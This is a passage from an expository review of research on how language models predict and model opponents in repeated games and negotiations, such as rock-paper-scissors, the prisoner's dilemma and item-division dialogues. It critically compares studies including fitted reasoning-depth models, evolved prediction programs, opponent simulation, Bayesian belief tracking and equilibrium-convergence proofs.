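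To measure depth of reasoning, Sohail and colleagues used the fitted CHASE model to estimate what each player believed about its opponent in every round. They kept only the rounds in which one level had a probability above one half, excluding 45 per cent of rounds. GPT-5 most often reasoned exactly one level above its opponent, whichever bot it faced. People and DeepSeek showed this pattern clearly only against the level-0 bot. By the last round of each block, the fitted beliefs of GPT-5 and of the deeper-reasoning people favoured the opponent's true level more than chance, and GPT-5's were more accurate.

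These beliefs come mostly from the bot's moves. The player's choices determine five settings, including maximum depth and sensitivity to evidence, and the model then computes the rest of the trajectory by applying Bayes' rule to the bot's moves. Because the bots are CHASE players fixed at one level, a sensitive CHASE model will usually identify them. The result shows that GPT-5's choices fit those of a sensitive, deep reasoner, but it doesn't show what GPT-5 believed in each round. Players whose fitted beliefs were right more often didn't clearly score higher, with a rank correlation of only 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.16 for people.

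The comparison with people also favoured the models, because each prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Buergi and colleagues estimated that 79 per cent of their participants could reason at level 3, the depth needed against the level-2 bot. In Sohail and colleagues' online sample, it was 80 of 184, or 43 per cent. GPT-5 beat the online sample convincingly, but the gap might be smaller with Buergi's participants or if people could see the previous rounds.

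### Programs evolved to predict choices

A fixed list of rules can miss the one a player uses. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had a computer search for the rules instead. Their data come from 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. The choices of 411 people came from an earlier experiment, and four models played 20 games against each bot: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight gpt-oss 120B (all 2025).

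Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, 90 per cent of the time. The other eight count patterns in the opponent's moves to predict the next one, then play the move that beats it.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. Their advantage was largest against two bots whose next move depends on whether they won, lost or tied the last round. People and gpt-oss 120B did no better than chance against those two, and no player beat the most complicated fixed rule. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and gpt-oss 120B won less often than random play would, while the other three models did slightly better than random. Over a game, people's win rate against the fixed bots approached that of the stronger models, so the main difference was how quickly they learned. The win rate of gpt-oss 120B fell as the log grew longer.

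To find a rule for each player, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program and keeps the versions that score best. A program scored well if it predicted the player's next move and was easy to understand. They then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. On games kept out of the search, the best programs predicted every player better than a version of experience-weighted attraction with a two-round memory, and at least as well as a neural network.

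All the chosen programs learn the value of moves from rewards and keep a record of the opponent's moves. The program fitted to human choices records three numbers, the recent frequencies of rock, paper and scissors. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a three-by-three table of how often the opponent plays each move given its own previous move. The program for GPT-5.1 uses the previous two moves, so its table has 27 numbers.

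Suppose an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each move occurs a third of the time, so the overall frequencies don't help predict the next one. The Gemini program's table soon shows that paper follows rock, so after rock the program predicts paper, calculates the payoff of each reply and becomes more likely to choose scissors.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they maintain more complex models of their opponents. The programs allow other explanations. The human program also has a table of 27 learned values, which depend on both players' previous moves. If its frequencies put most weight on the latest move, this table can learn to play scissors after the opponent's rock without predicting that the opponent will play paper next. The Gemini program could learn faster just because it also learns from what the two unchosen moves would have earned,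 while the human program learns only from the move it played. Removing one component at a time and letting the programs play the bots would show which component produces the advantage.

### Could a pattern tracker pass for a deep reasoner?

The two studies describe similar models very differently. Sohail and colleagues credit GPT-5 with reasoning up to level 3. In Wang and colleagues' programs, every player, including GPT-5.1, is at level 1, because the programs predict the opponent's moves without considering what the opponent expects. These results may differ more because of the candidate rules each study used than because of the differences in models and opponents.

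A player can beat Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors bots without recursive reasoning. The level-0 bot repeats the move it has favoured lately, and the level-1 bot plays the move that beats the player's recent favourite. The level-2 bot predicts that the player will counter the bot's recent favourite, and plays the move that beats that counter. For example, if it has favoured paper, it predicts scissors and plays rock. With a memory of one round, it would cycle from paper to rock to scissors and back to paper, whatever the player did.

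Playing in that order and the level-1 bot's habit of beating the last move are among the easiest fixed rules in Wang and colleagues' set. The bots' patterns are less regular because they average over several rounds and sometimes deviate at random, but a player who counts which move tends to follow which could still beat all three bots. The best reply to a level-2 bot is by definition the level-3 move, so a successful pattern tracker would make the same choices as a level-3 reasoner.

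Buergi and colleagues found that people scored lower as the bots reasoned more deeply, which they consider consistent with extra steps of reasoning being harder. GPT-5's scores rose instead, and it did best against the deepest bot, level-2. This may point towards pattern tracking, because the level-2 bot's steady rotation may be easier to detect than the other bots' habits. Alternatively, recursive reasoning may be easy for GPT-5.

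Buergi and colleagues used a model-recovery test to check whether CHASE could fit best even when players were using another rule. They simulated players using each candidate rule and then fitted all the rules to the simulated choices. The fits didn't reliably separate reward learning from versions of experience-weighted attraction, but they did separate CHASE from every other rule. Only the simulated CHASE players adapted to the bots over time as people did. CHASE also fit best in data from people playing each other, so its success doesn't depend entirely on bots built from the same model.

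These checks are good evidence that people do more than follow the simpler rules on the list. But model recovery can only rule out confusion between the rules it includes, and the main alternatives were forms of reward learning and frequency counting. The simulated players also used settings fitted to people. For the language models, Sohail and colleagues report parameter recovery, which checks that fitting a rule to its own simulated choices returns the settings that generated them. This check doesn't show whether a pattern tracker would be mistaken for CHASE or ToMk. A direct test would be to take the programs that Wang and colleagues found for Gemini and GPT-5.1 and fit them to GPT-5's choices.

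### From a good fit to the model's computation

Different programs can predict the same player almost equally well. Wang and colleagues refitted each program's settings to the other players' games. Among the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1, swapping programs reduced the average probability of the actual move by at most 0.017. The Gemini 2.5 Flash program gives its own player's moves a probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The choices therefore hardly show whether a model's record of its opponent has 9 entries or 27. They do distinguish the models from people, since the human program was clearly worse at predicting the models, and the models' programs were clearly worse at predicting people.

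The language model that wrote the programs may also have influenced what they contain. Its instructions described it as an expert in behavioural game theory, where reward learning and opponent modelling are standard ideas, and asked for models of human behaviour. Finding both ideas in most of the successful programs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the search had started without them.

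Wang and colleagues also replayed the recorded games and had each program choose a move in every round. The programs' win rates closely matched the players' real ones, especially against the fixed bots. But each program was given the player's real history, so the replay could miss the kind of failure that appeared when the reward-learning rule fitted to DeepSeek played on its own.

The fitted rules store a value and adjust it after every round. The models can't literally play this way, because in both studies each move came from a separate request, with the log in the prompt, and nothing else carried over between rounds. This difference may not show in the choices. With a learning rate of 0.3, moves more than ten rounds old have a combined weight of under 3 per cent, so a stored value and a fresh reading of the last ten rounds would lead to nearly the same forecast.

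Both teams accept this limit. Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses about how the players choose, supported by the programs' predictive accuracy. Sohail and colleagues say that a closed model's choices can't explain the mechanism that produces them. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for the programs' components in a model's activations, which they could do with the open-weight gpt-oss 120B. As with the probes described earlier, finding the opponent's move frequencies there would be little evidence that the model uses them unless changing those activations also changed its next move as the program predicts.

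## Giving a model an explicit opponent model

Researchers who fit rules to a player's moves can only infer how it predicts its opponent. Others build the opponent model themselves, in separate calls to a language model or in ordinary code, and check whether play improves. Any improvement may come from better beliefs about the opponent, but these systems also use more computation and compare more possible moves before choosing one, and either could raise the score by itself.

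### Trying replies on a simulated opponent

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate many times with the same opponent, with a log of all their earlier negotiations. In one game, a seller's item costs 43 to produce and the buyer can spend 63, so they have 20 to divide. In the other, each player holds 25 units of a resource that its partner values much more, and each gains 50 if they swap. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) played the buyer-seller game 20 times without help, they mostly earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

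The researchers' method, published in February 2026, follows smooth fictitious play, which adds random noise to the best response:

$$\pi_t(a) = \Pr\left[a \in \arg\max_{a'} \left(\mathbb E_{o\sim \hat q_t}[u(a',o)] + \eta_t\,\epsilon(a')\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_t(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$, $\hat q_t$ is the frequency of the opponent's past moves, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\eta_t$ is its size, which shrinks over time. The noise makes the player harder to exploit. Over $T$ rounds, the payoff the player loses compared with always playing the best single action grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so its average loss per round approaches zero against any opponent.

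Like the single-round regret described earlier, this guarantee does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to different play, so a player stuck in mutual defection with tit-for-tat counts as having lost nothing.

Counting doesn't work for negotiation messages, which rarely recur word for word, and no program can search every possible reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore approximate both steps:

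1. A second language model reads the log, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays its part. When it is unsure, its prompt tells it to assume the best outcome for the player.
2. The player's own model lists five different strategies and writes a reply for each.
3. For each reply, the two models play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The player sends the reply that earned the most in simulation.

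The give-and-ask templates in the car-sale experiment also required a model to plan, but they didn't include how the other side might respond. Here a simulation provides a possible response, but it stops at the end of the current negotiation, so it leaves out any effect on later ones.

The table shows the published gains averaged across both games and both roles, against opponents run by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper gives no unit for the gains, but in the buyer-seller game they are probably percentages of the 20 at stake.

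| Average gain over the plain model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9.6 | 16.8 | 9.7 |
| A model judges the replies, no simulation | 6.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| Simulation, but no list of strategies | 7.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| Everything within one written answer | 1.8 | 4.6 | −0.1 |
| The model's ordinary reasoning mode | 6.8 | 5.1 | – |

Removing either the simulation or the list of strategies lowers performance by about 5 points on average, so better search accounts for about as much of the gain as simulating the opponent does. In individual games, many of these differences are smaller than the reported margins of error.

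The method also used 5 to 13 times as many tokens as the plain model with four candidate replies, and 13 to 29 times as many with ten. Gemini's gain rose only from 12.1 with four replies to 12.7 with ten, so adding computation in this way soon brings little further benefit. Nobody compared simulating replies with merely judging them using the same number of tokens.

The best evidence that beliefs matter comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who found that as the log grew, the reply that did best against the simulated opponent was more often the one that did best against the actual opponent. That could mean the simulated opponent became more accurate, or that the negotiations became routine and the best reply easier to spot. Giving the simulator a different opponent's log would show which explanation is right, because it would change the belief while keeping the computation and the search the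 same.

### An earlier method using prompts alone

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, had GPT-4 (2023) predict each opponent in a separate call before choosing its own move. For player $j$ at level $m$, the prediction is

$$\hat a_j^{(1)} = \mathrm{LLM}(E, H_j), \qquad \hat a_j^{(m)} = \mathrm{LLM}\left(E, H_j, \hat a_{-j}^{(m-1)}\right)$$

where $E$ is the current situation, $H_j$ is that player's past moves and $\hat a_{-j}$ are the predicted moves of everyone else. A player at level $K$ responds to predictions made at level $K-1$.

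In one test, five players tried to guess 0.8 of the average guess for ten rounds. GPT-4 won 65 per cent of rounds with this method, compared with 40 per cent when it predicted the others' guesses and chose its own number in a single prompt, much as in social chain-of-thought prompting. It won 42 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. That figure is the average of the published results, although the paper prints 32. So asking for a prediction helped only when it was done in separate calls. In a negotiation over three kinds of item, the advantage over the single prompt was smaller, 59 per cent against 54.

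The main experiments use $K=2$, where GPT-4 predicts each opponent's move from that opponent's past moves and then chooses its own. It never predicts what any player expects the others to do, so the gain comes from separating prediction from choice, not from recursion. Extra model calls alone don't explain the gain either, since a method that used them to criticise and revise GPT-4's choice won only 37 per cent of rounds.

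At $K=3$, the estimated depth of GPT-4's guesses was 1.89, up from 0.25 without the method and close to the 1.91 estimated for newspaper readers. But the procedure sets the number of steps, so this result shows that GPT-4 can follow the steps, not that it would estimate on its own how deeply its opponents reason.

### BOND: a belief over six priority orders

In the campsite dialogues described earlier, each person privately ranks food, water and firewood, which makes six possible orders. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, published in May 2026, Cui and Lin built a system called BOND that keeps a probability for each order. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (2024) scores how well the dialogue fits each one, and a program turns the scores into probabilities $p$. The program then rates all 64 ways of dividing the items:

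$$S(d) = U_{\text{self}}(d) + \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p}\left[U_{\text{other}}(d\mid\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is an order and $U$ is the value of division $d$ to each side. Finally, Cui and Lin trained another 8-billion-parameter model, the student, to write the belief, the decision and the message by itself.

The beliefs were better than those from simpler methods. On a Brier score averaged over the six orders, where lower is better, giving every order the same probability scores 0.139. The original system scored 0.085, the student 0.114 and a set of keyword rules 0.134. A prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.194, but its probabilities were vote shares from five samples. Such shares can only be multiples of 0.2 and tend to look overconfident.

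Despite its name, BOND makes little use of Bayes' rule to combine evidence across turns. When the program updated its belief using only the newest message, the best Brier score was 0.176, worse than ignoring the dialogue. In the version that worked, Llama processes the whole dialogue again at every turn and combines the evidence itself, and the program only converts Llama's scores.

The better beliefs didn't improve the decisions. When Cui and Lin replaced the planner's beliefs with equal probabilities for all six orders, it matched people's choices to accept or reject an offer slightly better than before (0.926 against 0.897, out of a maximum of 1). Its own offers resembled people's about as closely as before. These scores measure similarity to human negotiators, not points earned, but the planner's arithmetic suggests that points would hardly change either.

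Each person values the three items at 5, 4 and 3 points per package. If the planner considers every possible order of the other side's preferences equally likely, it expects each package to be worth 4 points to them. It therefore keeps everything it values at 5, gives away everything it values at 3 and is indifferent about the rest. Whatever the other side's true order, this division falls at most 3 points short of the best possible total, which is between 36 and 42, so even a perfect belief about that order can add very little.

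The student's written belief had little effect on its actions. When Cui and Lin replaced the belief with the true order, the student's action changed on 1.5 per cent of turns, and with a false order it changed on 1.8 per cent. A student trained without a belief field matched human decisions slightly better. The written belief makes the system easier to inspect, but correcting a mistake in it would rarely change the student's next action.

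### Combining offers with dialogue

Konishi and colleagues also use a program to track beliefs, in the negotiation over a sports facility where six GPT-4.1 (2025) agents must agree. Each hypothesis $h$ specifies how much another party cares about every issue and option. After an offer $d$ and a statement $z$, the program updates

$$P(h\mid d,z) \propto P(h)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat U_h(d)-u_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)P(z\mid h)$$

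where $\hat U_h(d)$ is what the offer would be worth to that party under $h$, and $u_t$ is the value the party is assumed to be aiming for at that stage. GPT-4.1 turns each statement into a signal such as "prefers issue A", whose probability is the weight that $h$ gives to issue A.

Suppose a party is aiming for 0.9, and its offer is worth 0.9 to it under one hypothesis and 0.6 under another. With $\sigma=0.2$, the offer multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by about 3.1. If the party also says that location matters, and the hypotheses give location weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the statement multiplies the odds by another 2.5. The program treats the offer and the statement as independent evidence. But a party that asks for something usually also says it wants it, so the combined factor of 7.7 is probably too large. The method also assumes that parties tell the truth and concede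 over time.

| Estimator | All six agree, leader estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates | At least five agree, everyone estimates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 estimates directly | 40% | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Program, offers only | 45% | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Program, offers and dialogue | 46% | 62% | 89% | 159 |

The rate of full agreement rises from 37 per cent without any estimator to 62 per cent, mostly because of tracking offers. Tracking dialogue as well adds 6 percentage points, about twice the standard error with 500 runs per condition, while the rate of agreement among at least five parties falls by 3 points.

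More accurate beliefs can't explain the whole pattern. Direct estimates by GPT-4.1 were nearly as accurate as the full method's, but only about half as many runs ended in full agreement. The offers-only program had the largest error and still did far better than direct estimation. The researchers measured error only for the leader's estimates, and an average over all scores may not reflect the mistakes that matter for a deal.

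The estimators also seem to help agents more with choosing a deal than with finding one. Even without them, an agent proposed an acceptable deal in 97 per cent of runs, but the final proposal was acceptable in only 76 per cent. Giving every agent the true scores, in the same format as the estimates, would show how much agents could still gain from more accurate beliefs.

### Keeping several hypotheses

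A program that tracks priorities needs a list of possibilities in advance. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, instead had GPT-4o (2024) write its own hypotheses, such as that the opponent counters the player's last move. In each round, GPT-4o predicts the next move under the three best hypotheses, and the program updates the score $V_h$ of each:

$$V_h \leftarrow V_h + 0.3\,(r_h - V_h)$$

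where $r_h$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent trusts a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, that takes four correct predictions in a row, and one mistake lowers a perfect score to 0.4.

This works well for opponents with a fixed pattern but poorly for random ones. If an opponent goes left 70 per cent of the time, the best prediction is "left" in every round. That prediction scores only 0.4 on average, so the agent would distrust it in most rounds. A Bayesian player would instead forecast a 70 per cent chance of "left".

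The full agent also reflects on each result and revises its strategy. An earlier agent, Hypothetical Mind, uses the hypotheses without reflection or strategy revision, so comparing the two agents shows what prediction achieves alone. They did about equally well against rock-paper-scissors opponents that always made the same move, but the full agent scored higher against opponents that changed their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, Hypothetical Mind defected against tit-for-tat and stayed in mutual defection, while the full agent returned to cooperation. The paper charts these results as averages over five runs but doesn't state the size of the gains.

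The gain over Hypothetical Mind therefore comes from turning predictions into a better strategy. It is less clear how, because the reflection formula can't favour cooperation. The formula compares the player's payoff with the most it could have earned against the opponent's actual move. In this version of the game, defecting earns 10 instead of 6 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 0 against a defector, so it never produces regret. GPT-4o's reasoning about the log may have restored cooperation despite the formula. Plain GPT-4o, with no opponent model, did best against GRIM and two other language-model opponents.

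Liu, Zhang and Wen also prove that their agent converges to a best response if the opponent's strategy is fixed and among the hypotheses. They call the result a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium requires the opponent to be best-responding too. For example, defecting forever is a best response to an unconditional cooperator, but the two strategies aren't an equilibrium because the cooperator would do better by defecting.

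### When learning leads to equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a stronger result that allows every player to learn. The game continues indefinitely and everyone sees all the moves. Suppose each player's forecasts become accurate along the path that play actually takes, and each player's plan eventually becomes almost the best reply to its own belief. Then, with probability 1 and for any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a time after which

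$$d(\mu_t,\mu^*_t) \le \varepsilon, \qquad d(\mu,\nu)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n}\sup_{E\in\mathcal B^n}|\mu(E)-\nu(E)|$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution over future play, and $\mu^*_t$ is the distribution under some set of strategies from which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. The set $\mathcal B^n$ contains every event that depends only on the next $n$ rounds, so the distance gives most weight to the near future.

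Kang applies this to a player that draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and plays the best long-run reply to it. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the player loses at most $1-\sum_h p(h)^2$ compared with best-responding to its whole belief. If it gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is at most 0.02. The proof for this player needs several assumptions, which measured behaviour supports unevenly:

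| Assumption | Support from measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The game belongs to a class that excludes rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek | holds for the prisoner's dilemma |
| The player's list of hypotheses is finite and includes the opponent's true strategy | a researcher can arrange it, but nobody has shown it for unaided models |
| The player updates by Bayes' rule | partial: updates usually go the right way but shrink |
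| Play eventually reveals the true strategy, or one that calls for the same replies | fails in some games against tit-for-tat |
| The player finds the best long-run reply to the sampled hypothesis and carries it out | weak without outside help |

A model whose updates are too small can still converge. If it always moves its log odds by a quarter of the correct amount, its belief approaches certainty, only more slowly. But if its updates shrink because it averages over the game log, its confidence levels off, and the loss from sampling a wrong hypothesis may never disappear. The experiments by Sobotka and colleagues don't show which happens. Their models' bias towards one option label is also a problem for the last assumption, unless the bias fades in longer games.

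Tit-for-tat is the clearest case in which play fails to reveal the opponent's strategy. Mutual defection led the model studied by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube to mistake a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects. The moves in such a game match an equilibrium in which both players always defect, so a model can reach equilibrium with a wrong belief about its opponent and a low payoff.

Kang also proves that, under similar conditions, players who predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

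### Testing the theorem on Qwen

Kang (2026) tested three procedures on Qwen3.5-27B. Copies of the model played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for at least 200 rounds. The first procedure asked for a move directly, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off. The second used social chain-of-thought prompting. In the third, the model named the opponent's strategy from a short list, and the system then simulated candidate strategies against that strategy to find the one with the highest long-run payoff.

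In rounds 190 to 200, every combination of game and procedure produced moves that fitted some equilibrium, except direct choice in one game. Kang then described a cooperative pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponents to follow it. Agents using the third procedure kept to the pattern in at least 99.5 per cent of those rounds in every game, while agents using the other two never did. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, the figures were 73 to 79 per cent for the third procedure and at most 15 per cent for the others.

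All three procedures received the same log, rules and strategy descriptions, so the difference comes from how they used them. The third differs in naming a whole strategy and in comparing long-run plans, and Kang didn't test these separately. Comparing plans is the likelier cause, because the prompt had already supplied a favourable belief about the opponent. Kang also kept lookalike strategies off the list, which makes the opponent's strategy easier to identify. Researchers could test whether Qwen learns from the log by having the prompt describe one strategy while the opponent follows another. If Qwen does learn from the log, it should drop the suggested belief after a few contrary moves, whereas relying on the prompt would lead it to keep cooperating and lose points.
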